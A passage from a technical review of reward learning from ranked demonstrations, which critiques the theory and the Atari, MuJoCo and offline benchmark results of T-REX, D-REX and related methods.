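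That claim is true of the first comparison but generally not of later ones. A wrong reward that nearly matches the true one orders almost every compared pair the same way, so the wrong rewards that remain after the first few comparisons are the hardest to eliminate. With two features and comparisons in uniformly random directions, the chance that a comparison eliminates a wrong reward is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between its weights and the true ones. Averaged over all angles, the share of wrong rewards that survives k comparisons is 1/(k + 1). Seven comparisons therefore leave 12.5%, whereas halving the share each time would leave under 1%, and removing 99% takes 99 comparisons. Brown and colleagues reach the faster rate by assuming that the remaining comparisons are spread evenly over the remaining wrong rewards.

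Halving is a better approximation when there are many features, because most wrong weight vectors are then nearly at right angles to the true one. But removing 99% of the volume then determines less about the reward. With 100 features, seven comparisons constrain only seven weighted sums of the weights, so the weights can still change in 93 independent directions without affecting any of the comparisons. Some of those changes could reverse the order of behaviors that nobody has compared.

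The corollary has other demanding assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. T-REX learns its features and weights together, so the space it searches is much larger.
- Every label is correct. If each of seven labels is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%, and one wrong label eliminates the true reward. The Bradley–Terry loss tolerates some errors because it never eliminates a reward outright, but then the halving argument no longer describes it.
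- The comparisons are random draws from all possible pairs of trajectories. Demonstrations from one person tend to resemble each other, so many of their comparisons may be redundant.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that drawing random comparisons under the true reward is infeasible in practice. D-REX instead uses noise to produce varied trajectories and assumes that more noise means worse performance. Corollary 1 supports the idea that varied comparisons are informative, but it gives no reason to expect seven real rankings to be enough.

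### A correct ranking that leaves the agent where it started

A policy may not reach the best behavior even if the reward ranks that behavior highest. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, describe an environment with three behaviors, A, B and C. A person prefers C to B and B to A, demonstrates B and C, and ranks C above B. The agent starts out doing A, and its policy has to change gradually, passing through B to reach C.

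The program in the example combines the ranking with a second assumption, that demonstrations are better than the agent's own behavior. One natural way to express this is to make it probable that the best trajectory is somewhere among the demonstrations:

L = −log { Σ exp(R(demonstration)) / [Σ exp(R(demonstration)) + Σ exp(R(agent trajectory))] }

Suppose the learned returns are 5 for C, −2 for B and 0 for A. The loss is about 0.007, because C alone makes the fraction nearly 1. The penalty for ranking C above B is about 0.001. Both terms are close to their minimum, yet the reward ranks A above B. When the agent tries B, its learned return drops, so it goes back to A, never finds C, and ends up worse than either demonstration.

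Brown, Ek and Mullins call their story "a little contrived" and offer it as a hypothetical illustration. But they proved that no bound on this loss, however small, guarantees that every demonstration scores above the agent's behavior. The same holds for a loss that compares the demonstrations' average return with the agent's.

Their own method, LEOPARD, compares each demonstration separately with the agent's trajectories. With the returns above, comparing B with A would add a penalty of 2.13. They proved that if LEOPARD's total ranking loss is below log 2, about 0.69, every comparison in the data is ordered correctly. This requirement is strict for a large dataset because the penalties add up, and it is impossible to meet if labels contradict each other.

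The example is about these two losses, not T-REX, whose loss treats each pair separately. But T-REX doesn't compare the demonstrations with the agent's starting behavior, so a reward fitted only to "C above B" can also put A above B. The same failure is therefore possible unless some low-ranked demonstration resembles what an untrained agent does. In terms of Theorem 1, the agent in the example has a large ε_Φ because reinforcement learning never finds the policy that the learned reward scores highest.

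### What behavior alone cannot reveal

The case for rankings also rests on two impossibility results, which Brown and colleagues cite as proof that observed behavior, whether optimal or not, can't identify the correct reward without further information. Ng and Russell's degeneracy result covers optimal behavior, and Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) addresses people who make mistakes.

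Mistakes add a second unknown, the demonstrator's skill. Suppose a person racks five plates out of six and drops the other. The person may want all six in the rack and be clumsy, or may want one plate in six on the floor and be perfectly skilled. Both explanations predict the same recordings, so more recordings won't show which is right. Preferring the simpler explanation isn't enough either, as the title of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper states.

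Rankings can provide the further information that these results show is needed. If the person ranks an attempt with no broken plates above an otherwise identical one with a broken plate, that is evidence against the second explanation. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the learner still needs an assumption about human behavior, namely that the rankings reflect the true reward apart from random errors. If raters have a consistent bias, such as preferring whichever robot moves faster, a program given only their rankings can't distinguish the bias from a genuine preference for speed.

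### Beating demonstrations on every cost at once

One way to avoid modeling human mistakes is to look for behavior that would be better whatever the demonstrator wanted. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) assume that everyone wants to keep certain costs low, such as time taken and distance from a target. The weight of each cost is unknown and can differ between demonstrations. If the learner's trajectory is no worse than a demonstration on every cost, its total cost is no higher under any nonnegative weights. This condition is called Pareto dominance, and it doesn't require ranked demonstrations.

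Usually no trajectory dominates all the demonstrations, so the method minimizes a measure of how far it falls short, called subdominance. For one cost, where f is the learner's cost and f̃ the demonstrator's, it is:

max(0, α(f − f̃) + β)

Here β is a safety margin and α sets how steeply the penalty rises. If both are 1 and the demonstrator's cost is 5, a learner with a cost of 3 has a subdominance of 0, one with 4.5 has 0.5, and one with 6 has 2. The program sums these values over the costs, or takes the largest, and averages the result over the demonstrations. It is solved for the weights whose lowest-cost trajectory minimizes that average. Bad demonstrations are easy to beat by the full margin, so they contribute no penalty and don't make the learner worse, whereas every bad demonstration affects methods that match the average of the demonstrations.

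Unusually, the main guarantee can be computed without knowing the true reward. A demonstration is a support vector if the learner fails to beat it by more than the margin on at least one cost. If n of the N training demonstrations are support vectors, the learner dominates at least a fraction 1 − n/N of new demonstrations from the same population, on average over random training sets. With 40 support vectors among 200 demonstrations, the fraction is at least 80%. Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper, in contrast, depends on quantities that nobody can measure.

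Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on people moving a computer cursor to a circular target. Twenty people did 300 pointing tasks each, and the costs were the summed squares of position, velocity and acceleration, both along the line to the target and across it. The learned trajectories dominated 78% of held-out demonstrations. Maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that treats costly trajectories as exponentially less likely, dominated 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data. Human demonstrations are rare in this literature, but half of this task is easy. A straight path beats almost any human on the three sideways costs, so the results depend mainly on the three costs along the line to the target.

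The guarantee requires someone to supply the costs in advance and be sure that lower is always better, much as in Syed and Schapire's method. It doesn't cover anything people care about that is missing from the list. The method also needs known or simulated dynamics, and it solves a full control problem each time the weights change. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) describes that last step as impractical for many realistic problems and instead minimizes subdominance over a more flexible class of policies.

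### Bounds on how bad each demonstrator is

Instead of rankings, Kim and colleagues use a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the optimum. Their method keeps all the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit. A limit of 0.1, for example, means that the demonstrator's behavior must be within 0.1 of the best possible under the reward. The rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, which gives the limits a fixed scale.

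The results assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the rewards the method is trying to recover. Under this assumption, adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of surviving rewards but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations nobody has shown before and has a tight enough limit. Two further theorems bound how badly the truly optimal policy can score under any surviving reward. The first bound is small when some weighted average of the demonstrators' behavior is close to optimal and their limits are tight.

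The second doesn't need anyone to be close to optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit must rule it out, which works only if the limits are nearly exact. Suppose several people each know a different shortcut through a city. None of them drives the best route, but together they can show that every shortcut is valuable. Kim and colleagues simulated this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They left T-REX-style ranking out of the comparison, saying that it did worse than both and that it needs a strict order, which demonstrators with equal but different skills don't have.

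These theorems guarantee that the optimal policy ranks near the top, but not that bad policies rank low. A constant reward, for instance, passes every test. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, among the rewards that pass, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy known to be poor. They also show how to add comparisons of the form "this demonstrator is better than that one by at least 0.02", which rule out the constant reward directly.

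The declared limits may be harder to supply than a ranking. A person can rank two attempts by comparing them, but to say that an attempt is within 0.1 of the optimum, they need some idea of an optimum nobody has shown. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose rules out very little. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them against validation performance, which again requires some way to judge the result.

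Their proof that a T-REX-style loss can fail, mentioned in the previous section, also depends on which comparisons the loss includes. The construction has three actions, and only the first has any true reward. One demonstrator always takes the first action, two others nearly always take the second, and a fourth always takes the third. The data contain three correct comparisons, each placing one of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. Two of these favor the second action and one favors the first. Because the rewards must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when the second action gets all the reward, leaving none for the first action, which is optimal.

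The true reward ranks the first demonstrator above the two who prefer the second action, but that dataset includes neither of these comparisons. Adding both makes the loss lowest when the first action gets all the reward, if those two demonstrators take the first action 5% of the time. T-REX normally uses a complete ranking, which would therefore fix this example.

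## Atari and MuJoCo experiments with ranked demonstrations

In 2019, Brown and colleagues tested how a neural network fitted to a dozen ranked games behaves, which the theorems in the previous section don't predict. They used eight Atari games and three simulated robots. Each has a built-in true reward, which they used to rank demonstrations and score policies but hid from the learner.

In the main experiments, all the demonstrators were programs. Brown and colleagues trained PPO agents on the true reward, saved copies while the agents still performed poorly, recorded a trajectory from each copy, and ranked the trajectories by true return.

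### Eight Atari games

Each Atari game had 12 full-length demonstrations, usually from agents saved 50 training updates apart. For Seaquest the gap was 5 updates, because PPO learns that game quickly. For Enduro, the recordings started at update 3,100, because the agent scored nothing for the first 3,000.

Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with GAIL and behavioral cloning from observation (BCO). Of the three methods, only GAIL received the demonstrators' actions. BCO trains a model on random play to predict which action leads from one screen to the next, uses it to infer the demonstrators' actions, and then trains a policy to copy them.

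| Game | T-REX | Best demonstration | Average demonstration | GAIL | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 32,346 | 800 | 627 | 0 | 150 |
| Enduro | 587 | 84 | 39.8 | 0.28 | 8 |
| Breakout | 221 | 32 | 14.5 | 0.28 | 13 |
| Beam Rider | 3,336 | 1,332 | 686 | 356 | 568 |
| Space Invaders | 1,033 | 600 | 333 | 370 | 88 |
| Seaquest | 747 | 600 | 373 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −2 | −6 | −15.6 | −21 | −21 |
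| Hero | 0 | 13,235 | 6,742 | 0 | 2,167 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It scored about seven times as much in Breakout and Enduro, and about 40 times as much in Q*bert, partly through a trick that no demonstration contained. In Pong it beat the best demonstration but still lost to its opponent by 2 points on average. It scored zero in the eighth game, Hero, which requires the player to get through a maze, blow up walls, destroy enemies and rescue people.

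The two imitation methods were weak baselines. BCO scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL did so in every game except Space Invaders. Brown and colleagues had tuned GAIL's settings on expert play of Breakout and Pong and gave it ten demonstrations from the best saved agent, yet it scored only 0.28 and −21 on those two games. They note that Tucker and colleagues (2018) also found that methods of this type fail on Atari, even with near-optimal demonstrations. The comparison with the best demonstration is therefore more informative than the comparison with GAIL.

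The table reports the best of three training runs, each averaged over 30 games. Choosing the best run requires the true score, which someone using T-REX on a task without a score wouldn't have. If the runs' averages follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Brown and colleagues don't report the other two runs, so it is unknown how much choosing the best one raised the results. This choice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in Breakout, but it could account for much of the gain in Seaquest, from 600 to 747. Results on Q*bert seem especially unstable, since the score rose to 66,082 when the exact ranking was replaced by human raters' comparisons, about 24% of which were wrong.

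### Fewer labels, weaker demonstrations

Brown and colleagues also compared T-REX with the system of Ibarz and colleagues (2018), which starts from demonstrations and then collects preferences throughout training, using 3,400 preference labels per game. Ranking 12 demonstrations takes at most 66 comparisons, or about 30 with efficient sorting. In both cases, a program computed the preferences from the true reward.

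Comparing the number of labels overstates the difference in human effort, because a T-REX rater compares two whole games, whereas raters in the preference method that Ibarz and colleagues built on compare clips lasting one or two seconds.

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and the older system did so in three of nine. But the older system's demonstrations were on average 38 times better than T-REX's, by Brown and colleagues' calculation. In Seaquest, for example, the older system's best demonstration scored 101,120, and T-REX's best scored 600. Good demonstrations are hard to beat even with access to the true reward. DQfD, the algorithm that Ibarz and colleagues extended, trains on both demonstrations and the true reward, and it beat the best demonstration in only 14 of 41 Atari games.

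In absolute scores, the two systems were about even on the seven games they shared. T-REX scored higher on Breakout (221 against 85), Q*bert (32,346 against 14,000) and Seaquest (747 against 500). The older system scored higher on Beam Rider, Enduro, Pong and Hero. On Hero, it scored 35,000 and T-REX scored 0.

The main Atari results don't include a PPO agent fully trained on the true reward, so the stronger demonstrations also serve as a rough standard for good play. Of the seven shared games, T-REX beat the best of the stronger demonstrations only in Breakout, where it scored 221 against 79. It reached about a sixth of that standard in Beam Rider and less than 1% in Seaquest. T-REX learned from little information to play better than very poor players, but its policies were still far from good in most of these games.

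### Three walking robots

The MuJoCo tests used the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500 updates, saved a copy every 5, and recorded a 1,000-step trajectory from each. They built sets of increasing quality, called stages, from the worst of these trajectories. The stages overlap, so Hopper's stage 2, which contains the 12 worst trajectories, includes all nine from stage 1.

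The table gives the distance traveled. The last column is the distance reached by PPO trained on the true reward, a practical ceiling.

| Robot and stage | Number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
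| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

These distances are averages over five PPO runs with five trials each, so they avoid the selection problem in the Atari scores. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight sets. In Hopper, it learned to travel 15.1, or 95% of the ceiling, from the nine worst trajectories, none of which went farther than 3.7.

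In HalfCheetah, T-REX can also improve on the demonstrator without learning a much better gait. The robots in stage 1 crawled, and T-REX learned a similar crawl that was nearly four times as fast but still reached only 24% of the ceiling. From the better demonstrations in stage 3, it learned a gait that Brown and colleagues describe as near-optimal and reached 72% of the ceiling.

On Ant in stage 1, T-REX traveled 4.9, about three times as far as the best demonstration's 1.6 but far short of the 182 that was possible. In stage 2 it had 40 demonstrations, including one that traveled 54.6, but it traveled only 7.3. Copying the best demonstration alone with BCO worked better, reaching 26.6. Brown and colleagues attribute T-REX's failure to a learned reward that matched the true reward less closely than it did on the other robots.

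Hopper is a weaker test than T-REX's large gains suggest, because GAIL also beat the best demonstration in all three stages without using rankings. The gap between T-REX and GAIL better measures the benefit of the rankings. It is large in stage 1, small in stage 3 and slightly negative in stage 2, where GAIL traveled farther.

T-REX also did worse on Hopper in stage 2 than in stage 1, although stage 2 used the same nine demonstrations plus three better ones. The reason is unclear. All five PPO runs in a stage appear to share one learned reward, so their average doesn't show how much the result would change if the reward were relearned from the same rankings.

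### Rankings with deliberate errors

A real user could not supply an exact ranking by true return. To test the effect of ranking errors, Brown and colleagues started with the nine stage 1 Hopper demonstrations in the correct order and repeatedly swapped randomly chosen neighbors. They measured the error level as the share of pairs in the wrong order and trained nine times at each level. Performance declined gradually as errors increased, and they concluded that T-REX is relatively robust to errors in up to about 15% of pairs.

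Nine demonstrations yield 36 pairs, so 15% is about five pairs. Because only neighbors trade places, the first errors are between demonstrations of similar quality, which a person is most likely to confuse. The test is less informative about serious mistakes. Ranking the best demonstration last would reverse 8 of the 36 pairs, or 22%, and swapping the best with the worst would reverse 15, or 42%.

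The errors were also random, so they tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A 15% error rate caused by a rater's consistent bias could therefore do more harm. The result also may not carry over to other tasks, since Hopper is the robot on which GAIL did well without any ranking.

### What makes these benchmarks easy

The demonstrations came from copies of a PPO agent saved as it trained on the true reward. Later copies differ from earlier ones mainly because PPO has trained them further toward high reward, so the ranked trajectories show successive stages of improvement. The learner has to continue that improvement, and it also uses PPO, which is already known to be capable of it. A person's good and bad attempts may instead differ in ways unrelated to skill, such as style, and a neural network could learn to reward those differences instead of the goal.

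The robots also have a simple goal, since faster forward movement is better throughout the range. A network that learns from slow robots to reward speed will therefore be roughly right about fast ones. Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) add in *SPLASH!* that HalfCheetah and Hopper repeat one motion, so even a short snippet captures the whole task. In a long game such as Hero, two snippets may show different subtasks, and there may be no sensible way to rank them.

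Their own method compares whole trajectories, thinned out to save computation, and discards any pair whose ranking conflicts with the score or with who won. They also object to the T-REX rule that a snippet from a better game must start no earlier than one from the worse game. They argue that this makes the opening moments a lower limit on the reward, so the learned reward can't drop below its starting level when a team loses ground. They report that their method learned accurate rewards in capture-the-flag, where the existing approach struggled. The method needs a score or a success criterion to filter the pairs, and its human demonstrators choose among ready-made behaviors such as "attack" and "defend".

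The Atari experiments also lack a useful baseline. On the robots, Brown and colleagues checked that the control penalty alone didn't produce forward movement. They report no comparable run on Atari, such as one with a constant reward for every step survived. In games where living longer brings more points, an agent trained on that reward alone might outscore a weak demonstrator.

### Reimplementation and recent papers

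The DI-engine library includes a reimplementation of T-REX, tested on LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land gently. According to its documentation page, *TREX*, the demonstrations came from PPO agents saved every 1,000 iterations, and the best scored about −50. The T-REX policy reached 200, which is usually considered solving the task. This shows that the method works outside the original code, but the page doesn't give the number of runs, and the demonstrator was again PPO trained on the true reward.

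Recent papers more often analyze or adapt T-REX than repeat the 2019 benchmarks. Kim and colleagues studied its loss on a constructed dataset, as described earlier. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem of mixed-quality demonstrations but leaves T-REX out of its table of comparable methods. Its approach needs no rankings because it estimates each demonstrator's skill from how the demonstrators' behavior differs.

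### A T-REX reward for recorded data

In *TROFI* (2025), Alessandro Sestini and colleagues, mostly at the game company Electronic Arts, used a T-REX reward to label a fixed dataset, as described earlier. They then trained a policy π with TD3+BC, an existing algorithm for offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded data alone. TD3+BC maximizes the average over the dataset of:

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

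Here a is the recorded action in state s, and Q(s, π(s)) is the estimated future reward if the policy acts instead. The first term favors actions with high learned reward, and the second penalizes departures from the data. The weight λ is a constant divided by the average size of Q, so the arbitrary scale of a T-REX reward doesn't affect the balance between the two terms. The penalty also keeps the policy closer to behavior the reward was trained on than in the 2019 experiments, where PPO was not constrained to stay near the data.

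The main tests used 12 datasets from the standard D4RL collection, covering three simulated robots and four levels of data quality. Scores are normalized so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. A program produced all the rankings from the recorded true returns. Each reported score is the mean of five training runs, and the table shows the average of these scores over the 12 datasets. ORIL and DWBC are offline imitation methods that received extra expert episodes.

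| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TROFI | 84.8 |
| TD3+BC with the true reward | 82.7 |
| ORIL | 67.2 |
| DWBC | 56.8 |
| Behavioral cloning | 48.6 |
| TD3+BC with a constant reward | 36.3 |
| TD3+BC with random rewards | 25.0 |

The constant and random rewards did much worse, so the T-REX reward carries useful information. But TROFI's apparent lead over the true reward depends on how Sestini and colleagues chose the scores. They tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% or 5% of the trajectories and reported the best result for each dataset. When the same share is used for all 12 datasets, TROFI's average is between 80.0 and 82.3, depending on the share, which is just below the true reward. Coming that close is still impressive, especially as 5% of a Hopper dataset can be as few as ten trajectories.

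On some datasets, TROFI beat the true reward by a wide margin, for example 80.3 to 59.3 on medium-quality Hopper data. Sestini and colleagues argue that the learned reward makes Q easier to estimate. On medium-quality HalfCheetah data, the correlation between Q and the discounted reward it is meant to predict was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one also improved the policy's score on that dataset. The advantage there seems to come from easier training rather than a better description of the goal. This explanation is less convincing for the Hopper data, where the correlations were almost equal, at 0.99 and 0.98.

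Sestini and colleagues don't report the score of the best recorded trajectory, so their results don't show whether TROFI beats it. If cloning roughly reproduces the average trajectory, TROFI far exceeds that average on mediocre data. On medium-quality Hopper data, TROFI scored 80.3 and cloning scored 30.0. Expert data leaves little room for improvement, and on expert HalfCheetah data TROFI scored 96.1, below cloning's 105.2.

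Sestini and colleagues also tested TROFI in a 3D city game, where the agent has to do things like ride an elevator, cross a bridge between buildings and shoot through a wall to find the goal. TROFI scored 34.5 and the true reward 34.4. They conclude that rankings can replace a complex hand-designed reward. However, cloning scored 33.8 and a constant reward 33.1, so the choice of reward made little difference on this dataset.

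They then repeated the ranking-error test by randomly changing the positions of 20% of the ranked trajectories. The score fell from 92.5 to 90.0 on a HalfCheetah dataset and from 34.5 to 33.8 in the city game. If the moved trajectories land at random positions, about 13% of pairs end up in the wrong order, so the HalfCheetah result fits the earlier finding on Hopper. The city game doesn't really test the effect of ranking errors, since even a constant reward does nearly as well there.

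TROFI failed on most of the Adroit tasks, in which a simulated robot hand uses a hammer, opens a door, turns a pen or moves a ball. With expert hammering data it scored 2.5, while cloning scored 127.9. The learned reward probably didn't cause the failures, because TD3+BC did about as badly on these tasks with the true reward. When Sestini and colleagues kept the T-REX reward but replaced TD3+BC with another offline algorithm, IQL, the hammering score rose to 127.6.

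## Rankings made by adding noise to a cloned policy

In most of the experiments described so far, a program ranked the demonstrations by true return, which a real user wouldn't know. People can rank them by eye, but Brown and colleagues point out that this is tedious and error-prone, and that it is difficult when the demonstrations are all about equally good. Their D-REX method makes its own ranking instead. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random some of the time, and assumes that the more often it acts at random, the worse it behaves.

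### The algorithm step by step

D-REX starts with a few unranked demonstrations and takes five steps:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations with behavioral cloning.
2. Choose a series of noise levels. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε and the clone's action otherwise.
3. Run the policy several times at each noise level and rank the resulting trajectories from most to least noisy. Trajectories with the same noise level are tied.
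4. Fit a reward network to this ranking with the T-REX loss.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward with reinforcement learning.

In an Atari game with |A| possible actions, the noisy policy has these probabilities:

π(a | s, ε) = 1 − ε + ε/|A| if a is the clone's action in state s, and ε/|A| for every other action

The first case includes ε/|A| because a random draw sometimes picks the clone's action. With four actions and a noise level of 0.5, the policy takes the clone's action 62.5% of the time and each of the other three 12.5% of the time. Robot actions are continuous, so the program draws each random motor command uniformly between −1 and 1.

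For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels (0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05) and ran the policy five times at each. For Atari, they used five levels (0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with 20 runs each. Each schedule produces 100 trajectories, which form 4,750 ranked pairs for a robot and 4,000 for a game, compared with 66 pairs from 12 ranked demonstrations. The extra pairs require no human effort, but they all come from the same clone and the same kind of disturbance, so the network learns less from them than it would from as many independent pairs.

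The program then cuts the trajectories into snippets, as T-REX does. On the robots, it skips pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, which made training more stable, and averages three networks that each learn from 5,000 pairs of snippets. On Atari, it uses 40,000 pairs and keeps the T-REX rule that the better snippet can't start earlier than the worse one.

Two details of the Atari version came from trial and error. The lowest noise level is 0.02 instead of 0 because a clone with no randomness often gets stuck. In Breakout, for example, it may never launch a new ball after losing one. Brown and colleagues also put four recordings of an agent doing nothing at the bottom of each ranking because otherwise some policies learned to sit at the start screen.

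The idea behind the ranking is that adding noise shows which features of the behavior matter. Suppose a clone of the kitchen robot racks four plates and breaks none without noise, racks two and breaks two at a noise level of 0.5, and breaks all four at a noise level of 1. The clone racks fewer plates as noise increases, so racking is probably rewarded, and it breaks more, so breaking is probably penalized. The color of the plates doesn't change, so it can't help explain the ranking. A reward that increases with each racked plate also gives six racked plates a higher score than anything the clone did, so the new policy has a better result to aim for.

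D-REX removes the work of ranking but lacks two advantages of T-REX. It needs the demonstrator's actions to clone them, although Brown and colleagues suggest that a method such as BCO could infer missing actions. It also has to run the noisy policies in the environment before it has learned any reward. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot arm acting half at random could break objects around it.

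Earlier methods by Boularias and colleagues (2011) and Kalakrishnan and colleagues (2013) also compared demonstrations with random or disturbed trajectories. Brown and colleagues describe these as special cases of D-REX with a single noise level and a reward linear in known features. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the D-REX ranking to an expert policy, adding different amounts of noise to the policy and ranking the results from worst to best.

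### Does more noise mean worse behavior?

Brown and colleagues claim to prove that, with high probability, each increase in noise lowers the policy's expected return. Their argument counts mistakes. Let β be the probability that the clone takes the correct action, and assume that there are so many possible actions that a random one is almost never correct. The noisy policy is then correct with probability β(1 − ε), so over T steps the expected number of mistakes is:

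T(1 − β(1 − ε))

Without noise, a clone that is right 80% of the time makes an average of 200 mistakes in a 1,000-step trajectory. The average rises to 400 at a noise level of 0.25, 600 at 0.5, 800 at 0.75 and 1,000 at 1. If mistakes are independent, the count has a standard deviation of at most 16, so trajectories whose noise levels differ by 0.25 will almost never be ranked in the wrong order. At neighboring robot noise levels, such as 0.50 and 0.55, the averages differ by only 40 mistakes, and about 3% of pairs would be in the wrong order.

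Without the assumption of many actions, the expected number of mistakes is T[1 − β + ε(β − 1/|A|)]. This rises with noise only if β is greater than 1/|A|, meaning that the clone chooses the right action more often than a random policy does. With four actions and a clone that is right 20% of the time, 1,000 steps contain on average 800 mistakes without noise and 750 at full noise, so the ranking is backward.

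The argument also makes several simplifications:

- Each state has exactly one correct action. In Breakout, many different moves are equally good while the ball is far from the paddle.
- The clone is equally likely to be right in every state, although it will usually do worse in situations that the demonstrations rarely covered.
- The states visited are independent of each other. In reality, one wrong action changes every state that follows.
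- The number of mistakes stands in for the return. But a robot that waves its arm over an empty table loses little, while the same movement beside a glass can break it.

Brown and colleagues address the third simplification with a result about compounding errors from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Applied to the noisy clone, it becomes:

J(noisy clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²(1 − β(1 − ε))

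*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the bound with J as a total cost and each step's cost between 0 and 1. The right side is therefore an upper limit on the noisy clone's cost. The limit rises with noise, but the actual cost can be anywhere below it, so it could rise, stay the same or fall. Proving that performance declines steadily as noise increases would require a lower limit on the cost at each noise level that exceeds the upper limit at the previous level.

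The upper limit is also too loose to be useful here. Even without noise, the limit for the clone that is right 80% of the time is 200,000 above the expert's cost, but 1,000 steps can't cost more than 1,000 in total. The limit excludes any possible total cost only if the policy makes fewer than one mistake per 1,000 actions. Elsewhere in the D-REX paper, J means return, where higher is better. If J means return here too, the inequality only limits how good the noisy clone can be, and it holds for every policy if the expert is optimal.

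Another theorem by Ross and colleagues helps explain why the same noise can do very different amounts of damage. If one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the remaining steps, a policy that makes 200 mistakes on average costs at most 200u more than the expert. The value of u depends on how quickly the expert could recover from a mistake, and it is large when one mistake ruins the rest of the attempt.

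The evidence for the assumption is therefore empirical. Brown and colleagues added noise to cloned policies for two robots and seven Atari games, and found that average returns fell almost steadily to the level of random play, though the shape of the decline varied between tasks. The ranking applies to individual trajectories, so a noisy run can still be ranked below a clean one that happened to earn a lower return. Some of these errors are tolerable, since T-REX still worked on Hopper with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order.

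### Results on two robots and seven games

The demonstrations again came from PPO agents that Brown and colleagues had partly trained on the true reward. The clone learned from 1,000 steps of behavior per robot and ten games per Atari title. The table shows average true returns over 20 trials, and its last column compares D-REX with the best demonstration.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | D-REX vs. best |
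|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | +77% |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | +418% |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | +226% |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | +61% |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 | +85% |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −168% |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | +2,552% |
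| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | +11% |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | +21% |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah, it did so even though the clone had a negative return and was far worse than the demonstrator. The clone doesn't have to perform well, as long as adding noise makes it worse in a way that reveals the goal.

Some of D-REX's gains are less certain. As with T-REX on Atari, Brown and colleagues trained three policies per task and reported the one with the highest true return. In Space Invaders, scores varied so much between trials that the margin over the best demonstration is less than two standard errors. On Hopper, D-REX's returns had a standard deviation of 1,574, and GAIL did better without using rankings. The huge Q*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points.

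Brown and colleagues report an average gain of 39% over the best demonstration on Atari, leaving out Q*bert. The table reproduces this figure, but only by counting Pong as −168%:

(226 + 61 + 85 − 168 + 11 + 21) / 6 ≈ 39%

A percentage makes little sense for Pong because its score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and ranges from −21 to 21. If the scale ran from 0 to 42 instead, the same drop would be 67% and the average gain would be 56%. Without Pong, the average is 81%. Beam Rider contributes about 38 of the 39 percentage points in the original average, while gains and losses in the other five games nearly cancel out. The individual scores are more informative than any of these averages.

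D-REX failed at Pong however one calculates the average. The demonstrator usually won and the cloned policy did even better, but the D-REX policy lost by 9.5 points on average. It also did worse than a policy trained only to survive, although D-REX beat such policies in the other six games.

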